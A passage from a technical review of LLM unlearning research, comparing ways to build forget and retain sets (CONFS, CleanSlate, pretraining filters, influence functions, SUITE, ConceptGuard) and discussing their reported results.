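The ELM results are therefore poor evidence for or against the textbook's quality. They also weaken the case for BiForget, because its largest advantages over the textbook come from ELM and OBLIVIATE. A fair comparison would use the same search and the same selection rule for all three forget sets.

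Even that would not show whether the target model should write the forget set, because BiForget also differs from the textbook method in its templates, second stage and size. Xu and colleagues tried other generators within BiForget, but they compared only how relevant the resulting Harry Potter text was, not how well it worked for erasure.

### CONFS, from claims to single facts

Kim and colleagues designed CONFS, published in September 2026, for requests about one person or other entity. It works in five steps:

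1. **Elicit claims.** The target model gets only the entity's name and recalls everything it can, five times over.
2. **Split the claims.** GPT-4o converts each claim into subject-relation-object triplets, such as (*Vasa*, year of sinking, 1628), and splits any that contain more than one fact.
3. **Probe further.** If the object has details of its own, the target model gets a follow-up question. A claim that someone wrote a certain book might lead to a question about its publication year. The probing ends if the model answers that it doesn't know.
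4. **Write questions.** GPT-4o turns each fact into a question and answer, or into two questions if the fact came from follow-up probing.
5. **Check consistency.** The target model answers each question five more times. A separate language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the recorded one, and CONFS keeps the question if the average is below 0.7.

That threshold is lenient, since a question stays even if three of the five answers flatly contradict the recorded one and two agree with it, which gives an average of 0.6. The check still reduced the set for 20 TOFU authors from 757 questions to 300, and raised the share that matched a fact from the authors' training data from 23% to 43%.

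The follow-up step could also add questions to the forget set that are not about the target. If the target is the *Vasa*, a triplet naming Gustavus Adolphus as the king who ordered the ship might lead to a question about his death, which belongs in the retain set.

Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with two other ways of building a forget set without the training data. In one, a language model freely recalls question-and-answer pairs, and the other follows RWKU. The RWKU-style set had 4,000 items, many of which invited an essay about an author's style or influences, whereas each CONFS question covers one fact. The table shows the average probability that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model assigns to the correct answer after erasure, for the 20 target authors and for the authors the model should remember. Both averages were 0.99 before erasure.

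| Forget set | Share of never-learned items | Gradient difference (target / retain) | NPO (target / retain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's exact set | 0% | 0.448 / 0.843 | 0.318 / 0.353 |
| Free recall | 91% | 0.716 / 0.759 | 0.562 / 0.454 |
| RWKU-style | 68% | 0.633 / 0.768 | 0.634 / 0.580 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.521 / 0.781 | 0.443 / 0.681 |

CONFS beat both alternatives on forgetting and retention. With plain gradient ascent, the ranking on forgetting was the same, though CONFS (0.372) was barely ahead of the RWKU-style set (0.385).

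More than half of the CONFS items still count as never learned, but this figure is probably too high because the matching was strict. GPT-4o counted a question as a match only if it agreed with a TOFU answer on both the attribute and its value. For example, one TOFU answer gives an author's full name and says he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CONFS had separate questions about the city and the country, and neither counted as a match.

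By the same strict standard, CONFS recovered only 38% of TOFU's facts. Kim and colleagues don't report separate scores for the recovered and missed facts, so the overall average of 0.521 doesn't show how much the model forgot of the missed ones. If those had fallen only to 0.781, as the retain set did under gradient difference, the recovered facts would have to average about 0.10 to produce the overall score. Most of the facts in the erasure request would then still be in the model. The real coverage is better than 38%, since at least part of the answer was present for more than half of the missed items.

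The advantage almost disappeared with real people. For ten celebrities from RWKU, gradient ascent reduced the score on direct questions from 0.521 to 0.065 with the RWKU-style set and 0.060 with CONFS, and the scores on neighbouring facts were 0.347 and 0.354, respectively. CONFS made a clear difference only when the method trained the model to say that it didn't know. The score on direct questions was then 0.368 with CONFS and 0.525 with the RWKU-style set, but the score on neighbouring facts was also lower with CONFS, at 0.488 compared with 0.529. The results for TOFU's invented authors may overstate CONFS's advantage because the model learned about those authors from neat question-and-answer pairs, the same format that CONFS produces.

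### Unstated knowledge, stable errors and outside help

Xu and colleagues attribute BiForget's weaker results in cybersecurity to Llama 3's limited knowledge of the subject, which makes its text less representative. This explanation fits poorly with the idea behind the method, because a model that knows little has little to forget, and a short set listing everything it knew would be enough. The explanation makes more sense if the model can recognise more right answers than it can produce unprompted. WMDP tests recognition with four-option questions, while every elicitation method depends on what the model can write. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the model a few examples from the domain, but someone would have to supply them for each new subject.

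A model can also fail to output information it has learned. Refusal training may be why the biosecurity textbook that Llama 3 generated for Zhu and colleagues was so ineffective. BiForget did much better with the same model in the same domain, possibly because of its second stage, but nobody has tested it on biosecurity without that stage. CONFS has no comparable stage and uses only direct prompts, so it could miss personal details that a model outputs only under adversarial prompting.

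The consistency check in CONFS doesn't distinguish true memories from stable errors. Kim and colleagues keep consistent but false answers on purpose, because the model would repeat them to users. This is the right choice for someone trying to stop a chatbot from spreading a falsehood about them. But a model may also be consistent because it makes the same guess every time. Asked about an unknown person with a Swedish name, it might always answer that the person comes from Sweden. Training it to forget that answer would weaken a reasonable association between names and countries, which is the kind of general damage caused by items the model never learned. The risk is greatest for private individuals, because the model has seen little about them and has to guess the most. Testing on RWKU wouldn't reveal this risk, because Jin and colleagues chose the 200 most viewed people from a list of celebrities.

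Both 2026 methods rely partly on an outside model. BiForget used GPT-5 once, to write its prompt templates, and the target model wrote all the data. CONFS has GPT-4o split every claim about a person and write the questions, which means passing possibly private information to another company. An operator can avoid this by running an open model privately. When Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the share of matching items fell only from 43% to 39% and 40%. Building a set took about four minutes per author with GPT-4o, less than the ten minutes the erasure itself took.

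## Searching the training data for what to forget

A curator can search the model's training data for a forget set instead of generating one. This should be easiest when the target is a particular text, because a program can search for its exact words. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with CleanSlate, a benchmark that simulates requests to stop a model from reciting certain songs or books. A company that gets such a request can look up the text, but it doesn't know which documents the model learned it from.

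CleanSlate covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books.

### When a model can recite a passage

Jha and colleagues slide a window along each text. The model gets 100 characters as a prompt x, and the next 100 characters are the continuation z. The window then moves on by 10 characters. The probability that the model writes exactly this continuation is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens:

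$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t\mid x, z_{<t})$$

A passage is extractable if p_z, the probability that the model reproduces it exactly in one attempt, is at least 0.001. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens, this threshold corresponds to a probability of about 0.76 for each correct token. A work is extractable if at least 5% of its passages are. Each request names 50 works that are extractable from the model, except for Olmo 3 7B, for which only 38 qualified.

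After a successful erasure, the requested passages can't be extracted from the model, and other works are unaffected. The model should also still answer questions about the content, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. CleanSlate includes 12,088 such questions. It therefore fits copyright requests better than a test of factual knowledge alone.

### How a song spreads through a corpus

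Jha and colleagues measure a work's spread by its coverage, the share of its words that fall inside an exact match with the corpus. In the midtraining data of the Olmo 3 models, which is used late in training, matches of at least five words cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of at least 25 words cover 56.4%. The matching text comes from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the song appears in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programmer's answer that uses the lines as filler text, a sandwich review and a page of pickup lines.

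The median work in CleanSlate matches 119 documents, and one matches 45,338. Some five-word matches are coincidences, so a match doesn't prove that a document helped the model learn the work. Long matches are better evidence, and they can appear soon after a work's release. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of it in matches of at least 50 words.

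Training data can also contain text that matches a newer work. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" is newer than the Olmo data, but matches of at least seven words cover about 20% of the song because it quotes a 1910 poem. A forget set that includes those matches would target the poem too.

Sometimes a model can complete text that isn't in its training data, so there is no document to find. "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, is newer than Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 32B, yet both models give parts of its chorus a high probability. The chorus is so repetitive that the prompt already contains most of the answer. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models still completed some passages exactly after matching text was removed from the training data. Some of these passages follow a pattern that a model can continue, such as a run of calendar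 dates or the letters of the alphabet.

### Search results as forget sets

Two of the curators in CleanSlate used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. One searched about 11% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, limited to topics such as literature and entertainment, and the other searched the midtraining data. A third curator searched the midtraining data for the longest exact matches with the requested text. Each curator kept the 100 best results per work and cut them into at most 128 windows of the same shape as the test passages.

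For comparison, Jha and colleagues built a forget set from every window of the requested works, so it includes all the test passages. They treat this as a stress test, though a company with a copy of the lyrics could build much the same set. The table shows results averaged over six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using SimNPO for erasure.

| Source of the forget set | Windows per model | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works |
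|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 2,432–3,028 | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search, midtraining data | 4,839–6,381 | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matching, midtraining data | 4,442–6,187 | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The requested works themselves | 8,084–67,323 | 99.4% | 86.3% |

On average, all three searches did more damage to other works than to the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. With keyword search of the pretraining data, the fall on requested works was 43.1% for Olmo 3 32B but only 1.0% for Olmo 3 7B. For both Olmo models, the search covered data from their own training, so searching the wrong corpus can't explain the weak result for the 7B model. It might explain weak results for the other four models, because the corpora searched were not their training data.

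The near-total success of the last forget set is partly due to its size. For Olmo 3 32B, it was about 25 times as large as the set from the pretraining search. Each run made one pass over its forget set, so the larger set also gave the model about 25 times as many updates. Jha and colleagues did not match the sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better text and how much from more training.

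### The same text under different erasure methods

Jha and colleagues reused the forget sets with two other methods on three of the models. These are the results for keyword search of the pretraining data. The last column is the average change across six tests of general ability.

| Erasure method | Requested works | Other works | General ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | −10.5% | −18.7% | −0.2 |
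| UNDIAL | −98.2% | −83.5% | −1.3 |
| RMU | −32.8% | −35.5% | −12.7 |

The retrieved text was therefore good enough for almost complete suppression, so the search alone does not explain its poor results with SimNPO. SimNPO also used weaker settings, with one pass over the data and a forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss, while UNDIAL made two passes with equal weights. Stronger settings might have closed much of the gap.

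The RMU average is not typical of any of the three models. Llama 3.1 lost 97.0% of the passages requested for removal, but its score on a reasoning test also fell from 64.6% to zero. The other two models barely changed on the works requested for removal.

### Why the forgetting spread to other works

No combination removed the requested works and left most of the others intact. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share too much text. A keyword search returns phrases that appear in many songs, and even the exact lyrics of one song resemble those of others. Consistent with this, SimNPO with the requested works as the forget set removed 99.5% of the extractable passages in other songs, compared with 66.9% of those in other books. However, almost all the requests were for songs, so the models may instead have learned not to recite lyrics in general.

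In every run, the retain set consisted of 1,646 WikiText passages, with no lyrics or novels, so the training didn't penalise a model for forgetting other songs.

The forget sets also contained a lot of text that the models couldn't reproduce. Of the 8,513 windows in the works requested from Llama 3.1, only 599 (7%) were extractable. The other windows may have added to the damage, as never-learned facts did when Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent. A curator could test this by keeping only the extractable windows in the forget set.

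The threshold also exaggerates the damage. Suppose a model gives a 25-token passage from another song a probability of 0.01, or about 0.83 per token. If the probability per token drops to just under 0.76, the passage no longer counts as extractable. A slight general weakening can therefore look like widespread forgetting. For the same reason, a 100% fall in extractable passages from the requested works means only that every passage is below the threshold.

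Some companies might not mind if their model stopped reciting other songs too. But the forgetting could also spread to poems, public-domain books and software licences, which users may want quoted word for word.

### From songs to concepts

Finding the text of a song is easier than finding everything about a concept, because a concept has no reference text to match. If someone wanted to erase the warship *Vasa*, a keyword search for "Vasa" would return documents about the Swedish royal house of that name and miss a passage about "the great warship that capsized in 1628". If searching for a song's text doesn't lead to selective erasure, searching for a concept seems unlikely to.

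But a curator may not need to find every document. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular training data from removing a behaviour or concept, for which a representative set of examples may be enough. It gives the example of a model that unlearns the steps for theft and, as a result, may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb. This spread is welcome when the target is harmful answers in general, but it counts as failure in CleanSlate, where the target is 50 particular works.

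CleanSlate also shows that a model can stop reciting a text without losing much of what it knows about the content. With UNDIAL and keyword search of the pretraining data, the models lost 98.2% of the requested passages, but their accuracy on questions about the content fell by only 1.6 percentage points. That average covers requested and other works, so the loss on the requested ones could be larger. Still, a forget set that stops a model from reciting a novel may leave most of its knowledge of the fictional world intact, so CleanSlate's results are a poor guide to how well the same search would work for a concept.

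Jha and colleagues ran both the search and the erasure on a server with eight H200 GPUs, 3 terabytes of memory and 60 terabytes of storage. The search needed all the memory. The erasure ran on one or two of the GPUs.

### Filters that remove text before training

Some developers already filter their training data by topic to remove hazardous documents before training. The documents these filters flag could also serve as a forget set. Zhu and colleagues tried this with very broad filters, but others have much narrower targets.

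In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to find training documents containing the biosecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biosecurity papers. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. In a test, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

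The list's precision is probably lower on real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier as a second stage, with a cut-off of 0.5, reduced that share to 0.94%. If 0.94% is close to the true share of hazardous documents, about nine in ten of the documents flagged by the list alone were harmless.

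This hardly matters for a filter, because a harmless document it removes is just one less document to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues removed everything the list flagged and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 35.4% on a version of WMDP without the easily guessed questions, compared with 43.0% for an unfiltered model, and 43.2% on MMLU, compared with 44.9%. In a forget set, a harmless document would become a target for erasure, so a curator who reuses a filter should set a much stricter cut-off.

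The two-stage filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. Building and running it took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. That is a small addition for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but far more compute than most erasure methods use. The filter also depends on experts, because both the term list and the classifier started from papers that people had chosen for WMDP.

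*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Hazardous phrases often appear in otherwise harmless documents, which a document filter has to keep or drop whole. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the compute used to learn medicine, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents.

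The token classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In larger models, lowering the cut-off to remove more text partly made up for a poor classifier, but some other knowledge was lost too. Much of the labelling came from Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model than the ones they trained. The developer of a leading model would have no far more capable model to use for labelling.

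In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a data filter to build a forget set. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. Only the documents in the top 5% became the forget set. While pretraining on the remaining text, they took one gradient ascent step on the forget set after every 50 ordinary steps.

They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model does. A model with about a billion parameters that had only gone through filtering needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU to that model raised the figure to 0.15 million, and gradient ascent during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. The loss on general text was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone. This suggests that an automatic ranking can supply a useful forget set for a broad field, at least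 for a developer who can train the model from scratch. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

Filtering has worked better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies disclose little about their filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much compute it took. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model, and Anthropic has described a classifier that removes text about weapons of mass destruction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but leaves detecting individual harms to future training.

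### Tracing an output to its sources

Keyword searches and classifiers find documents that look relevant. Data attribution tries to find the documents that actually affected the model. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a query q would change if the model had trained without a document z:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Without H, the formula is the same inner product that Kim and colleagues used to predict which knowledge an erasure would damage. A document gets a high score if training on it would lower the loss on the query. A language model's Hessian is too large to invert, so practical methods approximate the inverse.

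Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the influence scores identify the right text. They took simple facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and removed every sentence that mentions both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Then they trained small models with and without these sentences and picked the facts that were learned only with them. For each fact, they checked the ten sentences with the highest scores.

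At best, 35% of those sentences mentioned both names in one corpus, and 26% in Wikipedia. In a closer look at one method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A forget set made from the top results would therefore be mostly text that doesn't state the fact.

Those sentences may still have contributed to what the model learned. If a city's name appears often in the training data, a model may give it as the answer even if no sentence states that it is the capital. The removal experiment supports this. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences about the Wikipedia facts, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Even a perfect search for sentences that state a fact would therefore miss some of the text the model learned it from.

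Keyword search is a strong alternative to attribution for finding statements of a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced an attribution method, TrackStar, that did worse at this task than BM25, a keyword search method. Sindlinger and colleagues found that attribution beat BM25 on facts, but their main test ranked each sentence by the difference between its scores for a right and a wrong answer. The two answers differ only in one name, so BM25 had little besides that name to match.

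Attribution has also had trouble with broader targets. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the most influential documents and retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%, while removing half of the documents cut it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. A corrected method that penalised about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

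*DATE-LM* (2025) is more favourable to attribution. In one of its settings, removing the 30 training examples that an attribution method ranked as most unsafe improved the retrained model's safety more than removing the 30 that a safety classifier picked. Matlin and colleagues argue that such comparisons should include the compute that attribution requires, and regard it as an open question whether attribution beats lightweight classifiers on an equal compute budget. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues would take about 730 GPU-hours to reproduce, although their largest model was trained on only 5.6 billion tokens and they scored samples of about 5 million sentences. Nobody has yet used attribution to build a forget set from trillions of tokens.

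*Concept Influence* (2026) adapts the formula to concepts by replacing the gradient for a particular output with the gradient for a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept. The score then depends less on the wording of a single query. This is closer to what a curator needs, but someone still has to define the concept and find its direction.

Other researchers use attribution during erasure. *GUARD* (2025) compares each forget item's gradient with the average gradient of the retain set and adjusts the item's weight to protect retained knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) rewards the model for answers that an attribution method no longer traces to the forget data. Both methods need someone to supply the forget set first.

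## Experiments on the retain set and the boundary it draws

In the CleanSlate experiments by Jha and colleagues, models stopped reciting songs they had not been asked to forget, and the retain set contained no songs. A curator could add some, but would then have to think of poems, prayers and software licences too. To erase the *Vasa*, for example, a curator would have to list a few pages of facts to forget, but the facts to keep would include everything else the model knows.

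*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues) describes this as an asymmetry between two kinds of generalisation. Forgetting must extend from the training examples to every way of asking about a short list of facts, while retention must extend to a huge number of other facts that nobody can list. A retain set can only sample those other facts, and the choice of sample helps determine where the forgetting stops.

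Some erasure methods depend on that sample even more than usual. Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, treat retention as the main task and forgetting as an auxiliary one. They combine the gradients of the two losses into a direction g whose inner product with the retain gradient g_R is never negative. A small step against g changes the retain loss by

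$$\Delta L_R \approx -\eta\,\langle g,\, g_R\rangle \;\le\; 0$$

To first order, the step does no damage, but this holds only for the examples in the retain set. If none of them is about Swedish kings, the model may still lose facts about Gustavus Adolphus.

### Damage close to the target

Many studies check retention with MMLU, but most of its questions are far from the target. After erasure with RMU on WMDP, one model still scored 56.4% on MMLU. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a WMDP question before each MMLU question, and the score fell to 29.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The extra question may be distracting, but that can't explain the whole drop, because a model erased with their own method scored 43.0% on the same test. The RMU model also correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but it answered "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioned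 biosecurity.

RMU pushes the activations for forget items in a random direction. Ling and colleagues argue that this may produce activations the later layers can't use, so the model answers a harmless question that resembles the forget set with nonsense. Their method summarises the activations for retain text as a set of anchor points, and pulls the activations for each forget token towards a weighted average of the nearest anchor points. The retain set therefore also influences what the model does in place of the erased behaviour.

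*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports similar local damage in classifiers. The unlearned models differed most from retrained ones on the examples most similar to the removed data.

### SUITE, from 25 facts to 16 tiers

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a training and test dataset, to control how closely the retained knowledge resembles the target. Its four topics are the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship (court-ordered guardianship).

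For each topic, Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted 25 facts with one detail each. ChatGPT checked them, and then people reviewed them. Each fact has three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question replaces the name with a description, such as the disaster of January 1986. The training set contains only direct and reverse questions.

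Each question also has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini wrote those for testing, to stop a model from learning one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if a judge model finds it in none of the answers, so a single answer containing it, out of dozens, means the fact is counted as recoverable.

The retain questions fall into 16 tiers of growing distance from the topic, plus three control groups. For the *Challenger* disaster they look like this:

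| Retain questions | Subject or example | Share used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The shuttle *Challenger* apart from the disaster, such as the year it first flew | Half |
| Tiers 1–10 | From the *Columbia* disaster to the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Half |
| Tiers 11–15 | From the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill to the International Space Station | None |
| Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres | Half |
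| Same words | The depth in feet of the Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean | Half |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | A third |

The control questions can reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. If it can no longer give the depth of the Challenger Deep, it has probably learned to fail on any question containing the word "Challenger". A *Vasa* dataset could include a similar question about the first king from the House of Vasa.

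Gemini generated the tiers and people corrected them, but nobody measured the distances. The Salem list puts the fires of 1914 in Salem, Massachusetts, closer to the witch trials than it puts the Spanish Inquisition. Peleg and colleagues suggest that someone erasing a topic from a single model could use that model to find related subjects.

They generated questions with the same sentence form by telling a language model to keep the structure of a forget question and replace its names, dates and objects. This easily goes wrong, even in the prompt's worked examples. One asks for the mission designation of the *Titanic*'s last crossing and gives the answer "Maiden voyage", which the prompt's rules forbid as too generic.

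### The same methods with different training data

To test how much the dataset matters, Peleg and colleagues made a simpler one, modelled on an earlier benchmark called LKF. It covers the same 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster, but its forget set has only direct questions and its retain set has only questions from tiers 1 to 5. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on each dataset and tested every resulting model with SUITE.

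JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal. Peleg and colleagues introduce an improved version, JensUn++, alongside SUITE. PDU treats erasure as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Erasure method | Recoverable facts, plain set | Recoverable facts, SUITE | Retain accuracy, plain set | Retain accuracy, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
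| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

With NPO, the number of recoverable facts fell from 24 to 3 of the 25. With gradient difference, retain accuracy nearly doubled. Most of the damage from the plain set would not have appeared in MMLU scores, which gradient difference lowered only from 58.0% to 56.8%.

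The improvement under NPO has little to do with the retain set, however. SUITE's forget set includes reverse questions, which ask for the disaster's name, and the plain forget set does not. NPO trained on the plain set had therefore taught the model to fail when a question named the disaster, but not when it asked for the name. Switching to SUITE's data cut the share of facts recoverable through reverse questions from 92% to 0% and lowered retain accuracy by one point.

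The gain under gradient difference is more relevant to the retain set, but the settings changed along with the data. Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately for the two datasets. For gradient difference, they used a tenth of the learning rate on SUITE and gave the retain loss twice as much relative weight. This gentler training could account for part of the 21-point gain. The comparison is closer for NPO, because one tuning run on SUITE used almost the same settings as the plain-set run. In that run, SUITE reduced the recoverable facts to 16%, but retain accuracy was 33.1%, lower than with the plain set. It rose to 39.8% only after they tripled the weight of the retain loss.

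Tier 0 gives clearer evidence that the retain set matters. Before erasure, the model could answer 11 of the 25 test questions about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster. After JensUn++ with the plain set, it answered none. When asked for the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, it replied that it could not verify the information. After JensUn++ with SUITE, which has tier 0 questions in its retain set, it answered 9. The average over all retain questions rose by only 3.4 points, which would have hidden most of this difference.

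RMU shows the limits of better data. With SUITE, only 8% of the facts could be recovered through direct questions, but 96% could through reverse ones. RMU seems to have tied the forgetting to the shuttle's name. After training on the plain set, the RMU model produced gibberish for all ten test questions containing "Challenger", including one about a Dodge car, but gave readable answers when the word was lowercase. The strongest settings that Peleg and colleagues tried on SUITE still left 76% of the facts recoverable and reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

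The results of Peleg and colleagues support the claim that a poor dataset can make a workable method look useless, but not their stronger conclusion that the data matters at least as much as the method. The choice of method still made a large difference, with the share of recoverable facts ranging across methods from 4% to 100% with the plain set and from 0% to 100% with SUITE. The comparison also covers only one topic and one small model.

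SUITE has only four topics. Peleg and colleagues compared methods on the other three, and there too the knowledge closest to the erased topic was the hardest to keep. When they erased all four topics from Llama 3.2 in sequence, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts recoverable. Overall retain accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6%, but tier 0 accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. In a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, tier 0 accuracy fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

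### Learning the retain set by heart

A retain set can also mislead if the test reuses its questions, because erasure can then appear to have made the model more knowledgeable. After NPO with the plain set, Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on reworded versions of the retain questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions from the same five tiers.

The model hadn't known most of these answers, so the retain loss was teaching it new facts instead of protecting old ones. Gradient difference and PDU also train on the retain answers, and both did considerable damage with the plain set. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU instead train the model to keep its original outputs or activations on retain items, and they did much less damage on subjects outside the retain set. A curator can avoid part of the problem by checking which retain questions the target model can already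 answer. A forget set should likewise leave out facts the model never learned.

Peleg and colleagues also removed parts of SUITE's retain set one at a time, using JensUn++ and keeping the amount of training the same. Average retain accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the same-form questions, 49.5% without the same-word questions and 50.0% without general knowledge. These differences are small, and accuracy on the same-word questions oddly rose from 62% to 68% when training left them out. Tier 0 questions also contain the word "Challenger", which may be why the separate group of same-word questions added so little.

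Matching the two sets item by item had a larger effect. In SUITE's training set, every retain question has a partner in the forget set with the same format. Without this pairing, the share of recoverable facts rose from 4% to 40% with gradient difference, from 12% to 28% with NPO and from 36% to 72% with PDU. Retain accuracy also rose by one to three points for these methods without the pairing, so pairing improved forgetting but not retention. Pairing may push training towards the content because a change that makes the model fail on a question format improves the forget loss but worsens the retain loss.

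### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

SUITE separates one set of facts from another, whereas *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) separates harmful from harmless uses of the same concept. For example, someone can use knowledge of computer security to steal data or to protect it, and a safety team may want to remove only the harmful use. ConceptGuard contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts on 68 such concepts.

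The harmful texts come from an existing collection of unsafe GPT-3.5 responses. GPT-5 tagged each prompt with a one- or two-word concept and skipped subjects where even a request for information could be dangerous, such as bioterrorism. Two graduate students independently checked about 15% of the tags. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

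The same two students then merged narrow tags into broader concepts. They grouped examples that involved the same capability and harmful intent, differed only in the details of the attack, and could have similar harmless counterparts. They kept a group if both had marked more than 90% of the same examples for it, and they named the groups together. They also discarded groups of one or two examples and any they couldn't agree on, which cut the collection from 6,732 tagged examples to 2,583. The largest concept, cybersecurity, has 302 pairs.

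For the retain set, GPT-5 read each harmful prompt and response, identified the concept, and wrote a harmless question about it with a similarly structured answer of 180 to 250 words. For example, it paired a request for a script to steal user data with a question about how to protect such data. The students reviewed about 15% of these texts, with a kappa of 0.88.

Kale and Harris first trained models on both sets, which made them more willing to give harmful answers, and then tried to erase the harmful half. All the erasure methods used the harmless half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 rated how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were, each from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

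| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless set only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best method achieved only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful texts. RMU worked better on larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it achieved a separation of 0.26 with 3 billion parameters and 0.53 with 32 billion.

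How well a concept separated depended more on the model than on the method. The concept "automation", for example, was among the three best separated for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. A retain set that protects a concept in one model may therefore not protect it in another.

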